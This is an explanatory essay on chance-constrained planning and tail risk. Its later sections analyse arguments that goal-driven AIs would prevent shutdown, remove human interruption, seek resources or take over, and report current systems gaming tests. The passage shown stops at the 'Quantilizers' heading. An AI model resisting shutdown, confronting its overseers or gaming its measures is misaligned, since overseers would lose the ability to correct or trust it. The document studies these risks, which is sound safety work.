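Even with a low threshold, a warning system can miss many collisions. Balch and colleagues tested a threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, above which a NASA group treated an encounter as high risk. If two objects are heading for a direct hit and the tracking error S is 10 times their combined radius R, the computed probability exceeds the threshold 91.2% of the time. This falls to 64.8% when S is 20 times R, and to zero when S is more than 33.74 times R. For a combined radius of 5 metres, the system never detects the collision if the tracking error exceeds about 170 metres.

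Part of the reason is that random tracking errors make a direct hit look like a miss. With an error of 100 metres in each direction, the predicted miss distance for a direct hit is typically about 140 metres. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability for Conjunction* (2025) adds that the underestimate of the collision probability grows with the measurement uncertainty.

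These miss rates apply to encounters that will end in a collision, which are very rare. Carpenter and colleagues note that the computed probability can be interpreted as a degree of belief if all true positions are equally likely beforehand. On that assumption, a low probability computed from poor data is correct on average, because most such encounters are harmless, but it can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. An operator with 10,000 encounters, each with a computed collision probability of 1 in 10,000, should expect about one collision and would get no warning of it from the NASA threshold.

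Balch and colleagues also proved a general result, the false confidence theorem. For any true value of an unknown quantity, there is some false statement about it that standard probability methods will almost always give a high probability. The proof uses the statement that the quantity lies outside a tiny region around its true value. Few such statements matter in practice, but "the satellites will not collide" does.

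### Rules that do not reward poor data

Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. The operator manoeuvres whenever the gap between the ellipsoids is smaller than the satellites' combined radius. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, this caps the collision rate at 0.227%, provided the errors are normal and unbiased. Worse data make the ellipsoids larger, so they lead to more manoeuvres instead of fewer.

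Carpenter and colleagues test whether the data are compatible with a collision, and dismiss the encounter only if they are not. In the simplest version, which tests for a direct hit, the operator computes the P-value exp(−D²/2S²) and manoeuvres unless it is below α. The table compares this with the usual rule for a combined radius of 10 metres and a threshold of 10⁻⁴ for both:

| Tracking error | Usual rule: manoeuvre if predicted miss is below | Direct hits missed | P-value rule: manoeuvre if predicted miss is below | Direct hits missed |
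|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 280 m | 2% | 429 m | 0.01% |
| 300 m | 556 m | 18% | 1.3 km | 0.01% |
| 1,000 m | Never | 100% | 4.3 km | 0.01% |

The P-value rule causes more false alarms at the same threshold, and the vast majority of manoeuvres are already unnecessary. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also compared the two approaches across different thresholds, and found that P-value rules gave the better trade-off between false alarms and missed collisions.

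Under the usual rule, a stricter threshold weakens dilution but does not remove it. When the tracking error is 100 metres, lowering α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ cuts the share of direct hits missed from 2% to 0.2%, but each miss rate is still 200 times its threshold. The tracking error beyond which the rule detects no direct hits rises from about 700 metres to 2.2 kilometres. Under the P-value rule, the miss rate equals the threshold, and the same tightening increases the distance at which the operator must manoeuvre by only 12%.

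## When model error exceeds the permitted failure rate

The P-value rule for satellites misses one direct hit in 10,000 only if tracking errors are normally distributed. If an undetected sensor fault hides one in 1,000, the rule misses about 11 in 10,000. Every extreme reliability target depends on its model in this way, because failures that rare hardly ever appear in the data.

### What 1,000 observations can show

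Suppose a warehouse has recorded demand for 1,000 days. A normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 fits the records well, and under this model a stock of 147.5 units meets a target of one shortage in a million days. But once in 5,000 days, on average, a competitor closes and demand jumps to 300, so the real failure rate is about 200 times the target. There is an 82% chance that the records contain no such day and therefore no evidence of the risk.

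Deo and Murthy explain that with N observations and no assumption about the tail, no method can identify a plan whose violation probability is below about 1/N. A plan that fails on average once in 2,000 days has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 days. At 95% confidence, 1,000 days without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million days without a failure, or 8,200 years.

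Deo and Murthy tested how an optimizer performs with so little data. They drew 1,000 observations of demand in a version of their transport network with 30 distribution centres. They then used sample average approximation, which looks for the cheapest plan that fails in at most a share α of the observations. They repeated this 32 times and calculated each plan's true reliability. The light-tailed case had a joint constraint, and the heavy-tailed case had a separate constraint for each centre.

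| Target | Light tail: actual reliability | Cost | Heavy tail: actual reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.3% | 101 | 77.2% | 44 |
| 99% | 95.3% | 138 | 98.1% | 224 |
| 99.9% | 96.8% | 149 | 99.4% | 504 |
| 99.999% | 97.0% | 153 | 99.6% | 791 |

The plans missed every reliability target, and missed by a wide margin once α was below 0.01, where the optimizer could allow fewer than ten failures in the sample. At a target of 99.999% reliability, the light-tailed plans failed about 3,000 times as often as permitted. Tightening the target further changed almost nothing, because the optimizer already allowed no failures in the sample. The scenario approach avoids this false confidence only by requiring far more data.

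### Extrapolating from milder targets

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates very rare events from moderately rare ones. Deo and Murthy apply the same idea to decisions. Like Choi and colleagues, they make a plan for a looser target and scale it up. Their starting target is 80%, which 1,000 observations can support. In the light-tailed case, scaling the plan by 2.9 raised actual reliability from 73.3% to 99.999%, at a cost of 292. In the heavy-tailed case, scaling it by 34 raised reliability from 77.2% to 99.991%, at a cost of 1,511. Both costs were close to the minimum for the reliability achieved.

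Deo and Murthy could calculate these reliabilities because they had chosen the distributions themselves. A planner with only the 1,000 observations would know that the scaled plan was a good use of the money, but not how reliable it was. For target failure rates below 1/N, Deo and Murthy therefore suggest fixing a budget and minimizing the violation probability instead.

The method assumes that the tail keeps the same form beyond the data, so it would not account for the competitor's closure. Even if the form is right, the planner may have the wrong tail index γ. Suppose demand follows a power law and the planner knows the 99% stock level exactly. If the planner believes that γ is 4, ten times that stock should fail once in a million periods. If γ is 3, it fails once in 100,000.

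Choi and colleagues' decision scaling also depends on γ, which they say planners can estimate reliably without fitting a whole distribution. With a scaling factor of 1.2, if a planner mistakes an exponential tail for a normal one and aims for one failure in a million, the actual rate is again about one in 100,000.

### The optimizer's curse

In Deo and Murthy's light-tailed test, plans with an 80% target failed 26.7% of the time instead of the permitted 20%. The optimizer searched a vast number of plans using the same 1,000 observations and chose one that happened to suit them. A lack of observed failures can't explain the gap, because 1,000 observations typically measure any one plan's failure rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

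If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, the estimate for the chosen option is probably too high, even if each estimate is right on average. With three equally good options and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that it is called overfitting, optimization bias or error maximization in other fields.

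Under a chance constraint, the optimizer tends to select plans whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose the target is a failure rate of 0.1%. One expensive plan fails 0.05% of the time, and several cheaper plans fail 0.3% of the time. Each plan goes through its own 1,000 simulated trials and passes if it fails at most once, so each unsafe plan has about a 20% chance of passing. The optimizer picks the cheapest plan that passes, so it picks an unsafe plan whenever at least one of them passes.

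| Unsafe plans considered | Chance that the optimizer picks one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 99% |

The unsafe plans that pass have an average measured failure rate of 0.075%, a quarter of their true rate. Searching more plans makes a mistake more likely, although the increase is smaller if all the plans face the same trials and tend to fail in the same ones. A stricter target also makes larger mistakes possible. If the target is one in a million and the planner still runs 1,000 trials, a plan that fails at 1,000 times the permitted rate has a 37% chance of showing no failures.

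Testing the chosen plan on fresh cases helps, because an unsafe plan has only a 20% chance of passing again. But if the planner responds to each failed retest by trying the next plan, the selection effect returns. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment they call "disciplined skepticism", which combines each estimate with what the planner already knows about similar options. If 20 out of 21 such plans are unsafe, a plan that passes has an expected failure rate of about 0.25%, so the planner should not accept it yet. The safe plan would also need more trials, because its results look much the same.

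### Doubt about the analysis itself

More simulated trials don't help if the simulation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability of failure is

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 probability when the analysis is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the calculated figure.

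The same doubt about the model limits how much extra stock can reduce the failure rate. For the warehouse with normal demand, increasing stock from 147.5 to 160 units cuts the calculated failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion. With the same two figures for doubt, and if the extra units don't help when the model is wrong, the overall rate only halves, from two in a million to one in a million. The money would be better spent on checking the model, but an optimizer that treats the model as certain assigns no value to checking it.

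A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1% to 2% of cases. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse that a simulation error had produced wrong figures for the expected disappointment, although their qualitative conclusions stood.

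Ord and colleagues also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual flaw after the collider had run for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

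The corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion. The result depends heavily on P(failure | flawed), which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest term to estimate. Someone who thinks a flaw would hardly change the danger can accept the original figure.

Doubt about an analysis could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated probability is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They agree that some doubt always remains, but argue that independent lines of argument can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. It is difficult, however, to establish that the arguments are independent.

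### How long a test would take

Engineers can avoid some of this doubt by testing the real system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence such a test provides. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

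t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of successful testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must have believed it was roughly that reliable before the test.

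Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough to be practical. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a target failure rate of one in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

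The reliability of a redundant system depends on whether its parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, which runs once a second and fails only if at least two versions are wrong. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To verify independence, engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini add that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

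Evidence from past projects is also weak. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 22. Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of errors, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

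Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message was still valid, although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. For example, 10,000 simulators running at 100 times normal speed complete a billion hours in six weeks. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results recognizes every failure. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program doesn't, the argument of Ord and colleagues applies again.

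Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor would be allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the earlier Sizewell B plant. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, because a few lines of code are much easier to check than an air traffic control system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

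### Requiring the constraint for many distributions

A planner who doubts the model can use a distributionally robust constraint, like those in the wind-power study:

Q( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution Q in the set

Some sets contain every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Others contain every distribution within a radius η of the planner's model. The next table gives the stock the warehouse needs under four such sets, centred on the usual normal model. The radius is 0.1 for the KL and χ² divergences, two measures based on ratios of probabilities. It is 1 unit for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far demand has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

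| Reliability | Model only | χ² | KL | Mean and standard deviation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 123 | 133 | 151 | 199 | 227 |
| 99.9% | 131 | 144 | 244 | 416 | 1,134 |
| 99.999% | 143 | 161 | 1,515 | 3,262 | 100,145 |

The sets differ in size, so the growth down each column matters more than the differences across a row. The Wasserstein set allows demand to be 100,000 units higher than predicted in one period out of 100,000, because this shifts the average by only 1 unit. A rare enough jump also has little effect on the standard deviation.

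The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so raising the probability of failure from p to α uses only about α ln(α/p) of the radius, which is very little when α is small. The set therefore includes distributions under which failure is up to roughly e^(η/α) times as likely as under the model. At α = 0.001, this factor is e¹⁰⁰. With the Pareto demand used earlier (γ = 3), the warehouse would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ units to reach even 99.9% reliability.

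Deo and Murthy proved that, when more reliability requires more resources, costs grow exponentially faster with a KL set of any fixed radius than with the model alone. Wasserstein and moment-based sets have the same effect under light tails. In their transport network with light tails, a KL set with a radius of 0.1 raised costs by 33% at 95% reliability and by 120% at 99.2%. With heavy tails, the increases were 235% and 9,067%.

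Other sets preserve the original growth rate more closely. Under light tails, the χ² set raises costs by at most a constant factor in the limit, but under heavy tails costs still grow much faster than they originally did. For the Pareto demand at 99.999% reliability, the set raises the stock from 9,083 units to about 252,000. A divergence that penalizes large probability ratios exponentially keeps costs close to the original growth rate under both kinds of tail. So does a set that fixes the distribution of each uncertain quantity and leaves only their dependence uncertain, because dependence doesn't affect the growth rate.

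Deo and Murthy describe the faster growth as a distortion, which is fair if the model's tail is right, but if the tail is unknown, part of the extra cost reflects real ignorance. Kuhn and colleagues note that planners can shrink the radius as they collect more data. If the KL radius is 1/N, for example, 1,000 observations give η = 0.001. The stock then rises only from 131 to 136 units at three nines, but from 143 to 248 at five nines. The factor e^(η/α) becomes e^(1/(Nα)), which grows rapidly once α falls below 1/N, which is also where the data stop being informative. The set with known individual distributions avoids this increase by assuming that the planner already knows the tail of each demand.

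## The argument that near-certain goals make an AI take extreme measures

An agent that doubts its own model can never be completely sure of success. Several writers on AI safety argue that this doubt would lead a capable AI to take extreme measures even for a small goal, such as making a few paperclips. They are describing an AI that maximizes its probability of success. If an AI only has to reach a stated probability, its behaviour depends on how high that probability is and which plans can reach it.

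### Paperclips and a cauldron

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test is less useful than the one before, but the AI keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom limits the claim to cases where testing and acquiring resources have no relevant downside for the AI. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the target is a million paperclips, and the AI counts and recounts them because it never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed.

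Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, uses the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility. It therefore prefers a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9% chance. Nate Soares, in *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, suggests that more water might raise the chance because the cauldron could have a leak or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. The broomstick therefore keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

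*Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited time and in a bounded part of space. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips. Filling one cauldron by 1 p.m. concerns one place and one period, and its utility can't exceed 1. But the entry argues that this still isn't a task for an AI that maximizes expected utility, because more effort may always raise the probability of success.

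### The argument in steps

Put together, these sources give the following argument:

1. The designer gives the AI a goal with a fixed maximum, such as a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
2. The AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility. With only these two values, expected utility equals the probability of success.
3. The AI never considers success completely certain, because its camera or memory may be faulty.
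4. Some further action would always raise the probability a little.
5. The goal assigns no cost to that action or to its side effects.
6. The AI therefore takes the action, and continues in this way until it runs out of useful actions or resources.
7. More resources, stronger defences and freedom from interruption make success more likely for many different goals, so the AI seeks these too.

The last step applies what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that even an AI that cares only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to build ever stronger defences around it. Soares applies the same reasoning to shutdown. If someone switches the broomstick off too early, the cauldron stays empty, so the broomstick has an incentive to keep itself from being switched off.

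The fixed maximum limits the AI's total gain, but not the resources it uses to get the last small part of it. The warehouse that keeps buying stock until its money runs out has the same problem.

### What the argument assumes about costs

Even a small cost per inspection can make an AI stop checking its work. Suppose a batch of paperclips has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, and each inspection catches and corrects 90% of the remaining defects. If success is worth a million times the cost of an inspection, the AI should inspect the batch three times and then stop. If inspections cost a thousandth as much, it should stop after six, and it would continue indefinitely only if they were free.

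Bostrom expects a sufficiently advanced AI to need very little effort to acquire more resources. One self-replicating space probe could start the colonization of much of the observable universe, so the AI would have to build and launch only the first. He also notes that AIs without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources.

The assumption that some further action always helps is also questionable. Even when the probability of success is below 1, every available action might lower it. For example, another bucket of water could crack the cauldron. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the instrumental value of an action depends on its drawbacks, the constraints and the available alternatives. Even if successful plans often pass through a certain state, such as controlling a lot of resources, choosing to reach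 that state may not make success more likely, because something else may explain both the state and the success.

### Three plans and three agents

The following example is purely illustrative. An AI has three ways to complete a job:

| Plan | Cost | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10⁻² |
| Double-checked | 3 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Remove all outside interruption | 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |

A cost minimizer picks the cheapest plan that meets its reliability target. A probability maximizer ignores cost. An expected-utility maximizer that counts cost picks the plan with the highest value of

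(value of success) × P(success) − cost

| Agent | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Cost minimizer, 99% target | Ordinary |
| Cost minimizer, 99.99% target | Double-checked |
| Cost minimizer, 99.9999% target | Remove all interruption |
| Probability maximizer | Remove all interruption |
| Expected-utility maximizer, success worth 100 | Ordinary |
| Expected-utility maximizer, success worth 10,000 | Double-checked |
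| Expected-utility maximizer, success worth 100 million | Remove all interruption |

The expected-utility maximizer starts to double-check when success is worth about 202, and removes all interruption only when success is worth about 10 million. These figures assume that the cost of 1,000 includes the harm to other people. Counting cost restrains the AI less if the cost function is incomplete. If the AI counts only its own expenses of 10, it removes all interruption once success is worth about 70,000.

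With a 99% target, the cost minimizer chooses the ordinary plan, even if more reliability would add very little cost. At six nines, it chooses the same plan as the probability maximizer. It switches as soon as the permitted failure rate falls below 1 in 10,000, because the double-checked plan no longer qualifies. Tightening the target from one failure in 10,000 to one in 10,001 therefore raises the cost from 3 to 1,000. At eight nines, no plan qualifies, so the result depends on what the AI is designed to do in that case. Doing nothing is harmless here, but an AI that falls back on the most reliable plan removes all interruption.

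### When a threshold excludes every ordinary plan

The AI makes the extreme choice at six nines because none of its milder options is reliable enough. If it could also triple-check its work, at a cost of 5 and with a failure rate of one in a million, it would meet the target without interfering with anyone. Whether such a plan exists depends on what causes the failures. If checks fail independently, adding a few more can meet almost any target. The same is true of backup power lines that fail independently.

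Checks can't prevent a failure that affects every ordinary plan in the same way. Suppose people switch the AI off before it finishes in one run out of 100,000, and the constraint counts this as a failure. Any plan that leaves the switch working fails at least that often. At a target of 99.99%, the AI can leave the switch alone and still succeed often enough. At 99.9999%, it can't, because the target requires it to finish more often than its operators would let it. Every plan that meets this target therefore prevents people from using the switch, and the designer may have required this without noticing.

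The same comparison applies to doubts about cameras and memory. An AI with a 95% target can allow for a 1 in 1,000 chance that its memory is faulty, and stop. In a discussion of his *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Stuart Armstrong answers a similar worry by noting that such doubts might only lower an estimated success rate from 90% to 89%. With a 99.9999% target, a 1 in 1,000 doubt is a thousand times the permitted failure rate, so the AI must either remove the doubt or report that it can't meet the target.

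Operations research gives some support to both sides. A strict enough reliability target can make an intervention cheaper than holding more stock, but when the distribution has light tails, that target may be far stricter than any people use.

### Drastic plans can fail

A plan to remove all outside interruption could provoke the very interruption it is meant to prevent. Let h be the probability that people stop the AI if it leaves them alone, and f the probability that its attempt to prevent this fails and ends in shutdown. If a successful attempt removes the whole risk and the AI faces no other risks, a probability maximizer makes the attempt only when

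f < h

If people would stop the AI once in 100,000 runs, trying to prevent this with a plan that fails 10% of the time makes the AI 10,000 times more likely to fail. Even an AI that maximizes only its chance of success should then leave people alone.

This objection is much weaker when the AI expects people to stop it. If it is certain to be shut down otherwise, an attempt with a 90% chance of failure still improves its prospects. Gamblers with poor odds have a similar reason for bold play. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares the expected utility of confronting people with that of not doing so. It also notes that people who expect a misaligned AI to turn against them will try to shut it down first. In the inequality, their precaution raises h, which strengthens the AI's reason to act.

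Model error also counts against drastic plans, because nobody can test them many times. Suppose the AI estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis of the third plan is wrong, and that the plan would fail half the time if so. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 2,000, five times that of the double-checked plan. A probability maximizer that trusts its figures for double-checking would choose to double-check.

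An AI could also ignore this kind of doubt. If it searches through thousands of drastic plans and picks the one that looks safest, it has probably underestimated that plan's risk, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The plan may fail, but a failed attempt to take control could still do a lot of harm.

The argument also depends on the order of events. Bostrom's AI has already made its paperclips when it starts checking, and a failed check need not destroy them. If nothing that happens afterwards can undo the success, the AI risks nothing by trying further measures. An AI that must meet its goal again later has more to lose from provoking people.

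### A bounded goal leaves less to gain

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can either make a million for certain or take a 1% chance of making a trillion. The gamble produces ten billion on average, so the AI takes it. An AI that wants only a million paperclips has no reason to gamble.

More generally, an AI that already has a probability p of success can gain at most 1 − p. It will therefore reject any plan that fails more often than its current one:

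| Current chance of success | A drastic plan must fail less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 time in 2 |
| 99% | 1 time in 100 |
| 99.9999% | 1 time in a million |

Browne's investor follows the same pattern, borrowing most when success is least likely. A bounded goal discourages gambling only when the AI already has a good plan.

The limit of 1 − p restricts the risk of a drastic plan but not its size, so an AI may still use enormous resources if it can do so safely. For example, building a vast number of detectors to look for counterfeit paperclips could be wasteful without being risky. The bounded AI is therefore less likely than the unbounded one to try a risky takeover, but unless its objective penalizes resource use, it may be just as willing to use anything it can obtain safely.

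A more capable AI can carry out drastic plans more reliably, but it is also more likely to succeed with ordinary ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), however, models an AI that maximizes an imperfect reward. In this model, a sufficiently capable AI causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want, while one with sufficiently limited capabilities can use the same reward to improve on the present. This result supports the concern that the goal leaves out side effects, but it doesn't depend on the AI pursuing tiny gains in certainty.

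*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists other features of an AI that would make large investments in infrastructure less attractive: risk aversion, a short time horizon, and a goal that takes few resources to fulfil. An AI with ten minutes to fetch milk, for example, has little time to build a factory first. But it still has an incentive to use whatever helps before the deadline, and a probability maximizer may take larger risks as the deadline approaches.

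A risk-averse agent will give up certainty for a large enough possible gain, but an agent that maximizes its probability of reaching a goal never will. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) examines how to train language models to treat money, computing power and other resources as having steeply diminishing value. In its examples, the risk-averse choice is a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. A probability maximizer whose goal was to end with at least $5 would take the sure $5.

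### Satisficers that choose or build maximizers

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a stated level. Arbital suggests making the broomstick a satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Since utility is 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, this is a chance constraint with α = 5%. Arbital describes the rule as a genuine task, because there is no endless series of plans that each satisfy it better than the last.

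However, the rule does not forbid excess effort. Plans that flood the workshop or destroy the world after 1 p.m. also meet the 95% target. In the example with three plans, all three meet a 99% target, so a satisficer may pick any of them. The cost minimizer is safer because it favors the ordinary plan. Arbital adds that part of an AI may have an open-ended goal even if the AI as a whole does not, such as a component that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible.

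Armstrong argued in an earlier post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximizer. A maximizer achieves at least as high an expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, so the change is an acceptable way to reach the target. It may also be the simplest way if finding a good plan is hard and rewriting its own program is easy.

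A commenter on the post gave an example in which the satisficer has to change itself. Sally is a satisficer who wants at least 9 paperclips on average. A coin toss gives her either 8 paperclips or a place in the next round, where the host offers her 9 and then, if she refuses, 10. A satisficer accepts the 9, so her average is 8.5, below her target. A maximizer waits for the 10 and averages exactly 9, so Sally turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

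The example also works with probabilities. If the prizes are plans with an 85%, 90% or 95% chance of success and the target is 90%, the satisficer reaches only 87.5% overall, while the maximizer reaches 90%. But Sally only needs to commit to refusing the first offer, without maximizing everything else. Her problem, like that of the planner who would refuse a forecast, comes from applying the target again after new information arrives.

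Armstrong's satisficer also differs from a chance-constrained agent because it needs only a high average number of paperclips. As another commenter points out, it would therefore accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. An agent that must have at least a 90% chance of making nine paperclips would reject this gamble.

Building a separate maximizer may be even easier than becoming one. In the three-plan example, suppose the AI can write a helper program at a cost of 0.5, and the helper then removes all interruption. If the AI's cost function leaves out the helper's cost of 1,000, delegation has the lowest calculated cost at every target from two nines to six, so a looser target doesn't prevent it. The cost function has to include what the helper does, even after the original job is finished, to prevent this choice.

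One commenter on Armstrong's post doubts that satisficers would be so aggressive. Taking over the world would arouse opposition, so a satisficer might prefer modest requests that people are likely to grant. This is plausible if the target is loose and the AI accounts for opposition, but Armstrong argues that the satisficing rule doesn't require such restraint. *Agents that don't become maximisers* similarly notes that maximizing is compatible with satisficing, but not the reverse. Some designs proposed in response penalize side effects or limit how hard the AI searches.

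### Do AI systems maximize a probability at all?

The argument describes an AI with one goal and an explicit rule for choosing actions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an AI could find power useful for its goals and still not seek it. He separates three claims:

- Power would help an AI achieve many different goals.
- Many AIs would pursue power.
- Many AIs would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

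Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals may be similar. In the three-plan example, its other goals would count against the drastic plan and could make it unattractive. This is a good reply to the claim that every capable AI would behave like the broomstick, but it doesn't help if a designer builds a probability maximizer.

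The strength of an AI's tendency to seek power also matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) distinguishes cases in which a randomly chosen expected-utility maximizer is more likely to prefer greater power from those in which it is almost certain to. This strength depends on the costs and risks of seeking power. So even if AIs do tend to seek power, a particular AI might not accept a cost of 1,000 for one more nine of reliability.

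Thorstad also doubts that future systems would interpret instructions so literally. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. This is evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a system would do if training rewarded it only for results.

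Similarly, in a 2026 discussion of how AI models could acquire open-ended goals, Jemal Young says the idea that a system would become a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far". Young notes that developers already train models to be helpful, a goal with no obvious end point, yet these models still stop.

Current systems sometimes pursue a score at the expense of the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that these systems routinely write code that merely reproduces the expected test results, train on test data and downplay problems. It describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent. Such behaviour shows that an AI can exploit a badly specified measure without explicitly calculating the probability of success, but not that it would keep going after reaching a high score.

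An experiment with simple learning agents comes closer to testing a bounded goal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) rewarded agents for relieving their internal needs, with a provable limit on the total reward. In both tasks, agents trained with a standard algorithm learned to exploit this reward and ended their runs without solving the task, even though solving it would have been optimal in every setting checked. The agents did too little rather than too much, so the result doesn't confirm the story of the AI that endlessly counts its paperclips, but it does show that capping the reward is not enough to keep an agent on its task. Adding a modest penalty for the shortcut restored the intended behaviour.

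## Objectives that limit the pursuit of certainty

Designers can penalize only the shortcuts they know about. Several proposals instead change how an AI chooses among its options, so that it has less reason to look for extreme ones.

### A moderate threshold with caps

In the simplest design, the designer sets a minimum chance of success, such as 95%, and a maximum for each kind of cost or harm. The AI picks the cheapest plan that satisfies every condition. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, show how to write part of such a goal as limits on probabilities:

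P(desired event) ≥ 1 − α and P(undesired event) ≤ β

In the earlier example with three plans, the plan that removed all outside interruption used 1,000 units of resources. A cap of 10 units excludes that plan at every reliability target. A penalty on resource use is weaker, because the AI still chooses the plan once success is worth about 10 million. With the cap, no plan meets a 99.9999% target, so the designer must decide what the AI does in that case.

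A cap, like a price, works only if it counts harm to other people as well as the AI's own expenses. A cap on each task also resets with each new task, so an AI that can split a job into 100 tasks has 100 times the budget.

Limiting an average also leaves room for occasional extreme spending. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten oranges or apples for at most €1 each, but their method controls only expected totals. An AI could spend €5 on 99 trips out of 100 and €500 on the other, and its average would still be under the €10 limit. A hard limit on every trip would prevent this.

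If the reliability target applies to avoiding harm instead of achieving success, the AI can always comply by doing nothing, like the robot that avoids collisions by standing still. This works only if the target is limited to harm that the AI causes. If power cuts happen once in 1,000 days without the AI's involvement, an AI that must keep the daily probability of any power cut below one in a million has to take over preventing them.

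### Quantilizers

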